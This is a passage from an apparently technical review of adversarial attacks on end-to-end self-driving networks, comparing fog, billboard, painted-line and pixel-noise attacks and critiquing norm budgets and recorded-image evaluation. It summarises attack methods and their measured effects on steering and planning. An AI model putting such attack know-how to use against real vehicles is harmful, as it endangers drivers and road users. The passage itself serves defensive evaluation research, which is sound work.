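| Comma AI | 0.76 radians | 1.88 radians | 0.20 radians |

The first column of figures compares two foggy versions of the same scene, not a foggy scene with a clear one. If all these figures come from the same CycleGAN fog and test images, and the deviations are measured from the clear images, ordinary generated fog must have shifted AutoPilot's output by an average of at least 0.72 radians and Comma AI's by at least 1.12. Most of the effect on Comma AI would then have occurred without an attack.

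The improvement after retraining is large, but the researchers don't appear to have trained a new generator against the retrained networks.

### Why equal norms don't make these attacks comparable

A norm budget works for faint noise because a small enough change to every pixel is hard to see, but changes made with billboards or fog don't have to be small. The table compares the sizes of the three kinds of change on a 128 by 128 colour image. The billboard is an invented example because Kong and colleagues do not report the size of their changes.

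| Change | Typical change over the whole image, out of 255 | L2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| UniAda, simulated videos | At most 2 | At most 1.7 |
| UniAda, real videos | At most 5 | At most 4.3 |
| A billboard covering 2% of the image, altered by half the brightness range | 18 | 16 |
| Adversarial fog from CycleGAN, AutoPilot | 55 | 48 |

Additive noise with the same L2 norm as the fog could reproduce the fog exactly or replace much of the road with something else. In theory, the best additive attack at that norm would therefore always do at least as well as the fog. This is of no practical interest, because the fog has to look like weather and a person should still steer the same way through it.

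Norms also do not separate harmless fog from misleading fog. On AutoPilot, the adversarial fog had a slightly smaller mean squared pixel difference from the clear images than ordinary CycleGAN fog did (3,024 against 3,172), but the steering outputs for the two kinds of fog differed by 1.09 radians on average.

Machiraju and Balasubramanian instead propose "task-perceptual similarity", which allows a change if people would give the same answer for the altered image as for the original. This suits fog and billboards better than a norm, but someone has to check that people's answers stay the same. In very thick fog, for example, a careful driver would at least slow down. Machiraju and Balasubramanian asked ten people how realistic the images were, and 48% found the CycleGAN version convincing when compared with real fog. They did not ask people to choose steering angles, so their central assumption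 remains untested.

### When the attacked model drives

Every measurement so far in this section, apart from the lane-detection criterion, uses recorded images, so the network's steering errors do not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the network controls the car, and each steering error changes what the camera records next.

This feedback can weaken an attack. Suppose the network in the opening example responds to each metre of drift by turning the wheels back 0.25 degrees. If the steering is otherwise stable, an attack that adds a constant 0.25 degrees would then leave the car about a metre off centre instead of driving it off the road. Feedback can also make the drift worse if the car reaches a position that was rare in the training data and the network can no longer steer it back.

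Both attacks in *Adversarial Driving* run in real time, so they are fast enough to use on a moving car. However, the paper reports average shifts in the steering output, and we can't tell from these alone how far a car would leave its path.

Kong and colleagues tried a rough closed-loop test with a real car. A human driver drove at 5 miles per hour and turned the wheel according to the steering errors calculated for each frame, holding each for one second. With PhysGAN's sign, the car reached the kerb after 10 seconds and was up to 1.5 metres off course. The greatest deviation was 1.09 metres with RP2's sign and 0.47 metres with the original. Because a person steered, this is weaker evidence than a test with the network controlling the car, but it shows that the errors accumulate.

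DeepManeuver, by von Stein and colleagues (2023), searches in a simulator for perturbations that change the car's path. The UniAda researchers tested it on recordings, where it moved MotionTransformer's steering by only 0.61 degrees on average and pushed it the wrong way in four of seven videos. They suggest its focus on simulators as a reason. Its poor score on recordings is therefore little evidence about how well it would steer a moving car. The UniAda researchers never let an attacked network drive, so they did not test how their own method would change a car's path.

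An attack's effect also depends on where the car is. Boloor (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on simulated roads and found them highly effective on right turns but less effective when the car was driving straight. The lines produced activity in the network similar to that produced by entirely different training scenes.

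A follow-up, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), used Bayesian optimisation to place the lines. Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one and needs no gradients. It can therefore search directly for lines that cause a crash, whereas signed steps and AdvGAN need a differentiable objective, such as the steering angle on each frame.

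### Networks that plan a path

Many newer driving networks output a planned path instead of a steering angle. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked two of these networks, UniAD and VAD. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded one over the next three seconds. The signed attacks had the same L-infinity budget, and the repeated ones took five steps.

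| Attack | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| One signed step | 2.18 | 0.96 |
| Five signed steps | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| Five signed steps with momentum | 2.47 | 1.12 |
| AutoAttack (a combination of attacks) | 2.55 | 1.35 |

On VAD, five steps did slightly less damage than one, so the five-step attack can't have been close to the strongest available. The attack's objective may matter more than the number of steps. These networks also detect vehicles and predict their movements, and an attack can use its allowed noise to disrupt those tasks without changing the path much. When Zhang and colleagues directed all the noise at UniAD's planning loss, their defence reduced the error by 3.49 metres, or 58%, so the undefended network's error must have been about 6 metres. But this attack also changed signals inside the network, which gave it more freedom than an attack limited to camera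 images.

They then let both networks drive in CARLA while adding universal noise to the camera images. VAD's driving score fell by 32%, from 37.7 to 25.6, and it no longer completed any overtaking manoeuvres. UniAD's score fell by only 4%, from 39.4 to 37.9, although it had looked more vulnerable than VAD on recorded images.

The two tests used different attacks, so closed-loop driving may not be the only reason for the reversal. UniAD also drove poorly without an attack, completing just 4% of merging manoeuvres, which left less room for its performance to fall. Some figures are also uncertain, since the paper gives the defended VAD a score of 35.39 in its table and 26.87 in the text. Even so, the results are a good reason not to rank driving networks only by their performance on recorded images.

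Later attacks on planners, such as the pixel attacks in *Off the Rails* (2026), still rely heavily on gradient steps. *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds noise at several stages of a driving network, so the attacker needs access to the driving software as well as the camera. *AD$^2$* (2026) runs black-box attacks in closed loop and notes that end-to-end driving systems have had very little such testing.

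*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) makes other vehicles cut in or brake suddenly instead of changing pixels, and it uses none of the three families of methods. Its scenes are based on more than 500 real driving segments. UniAD and VAD both drove notably worse in this traffic. Such an attack is limited by how realistically the other vehicles must behave, rather than by a norm on the image.
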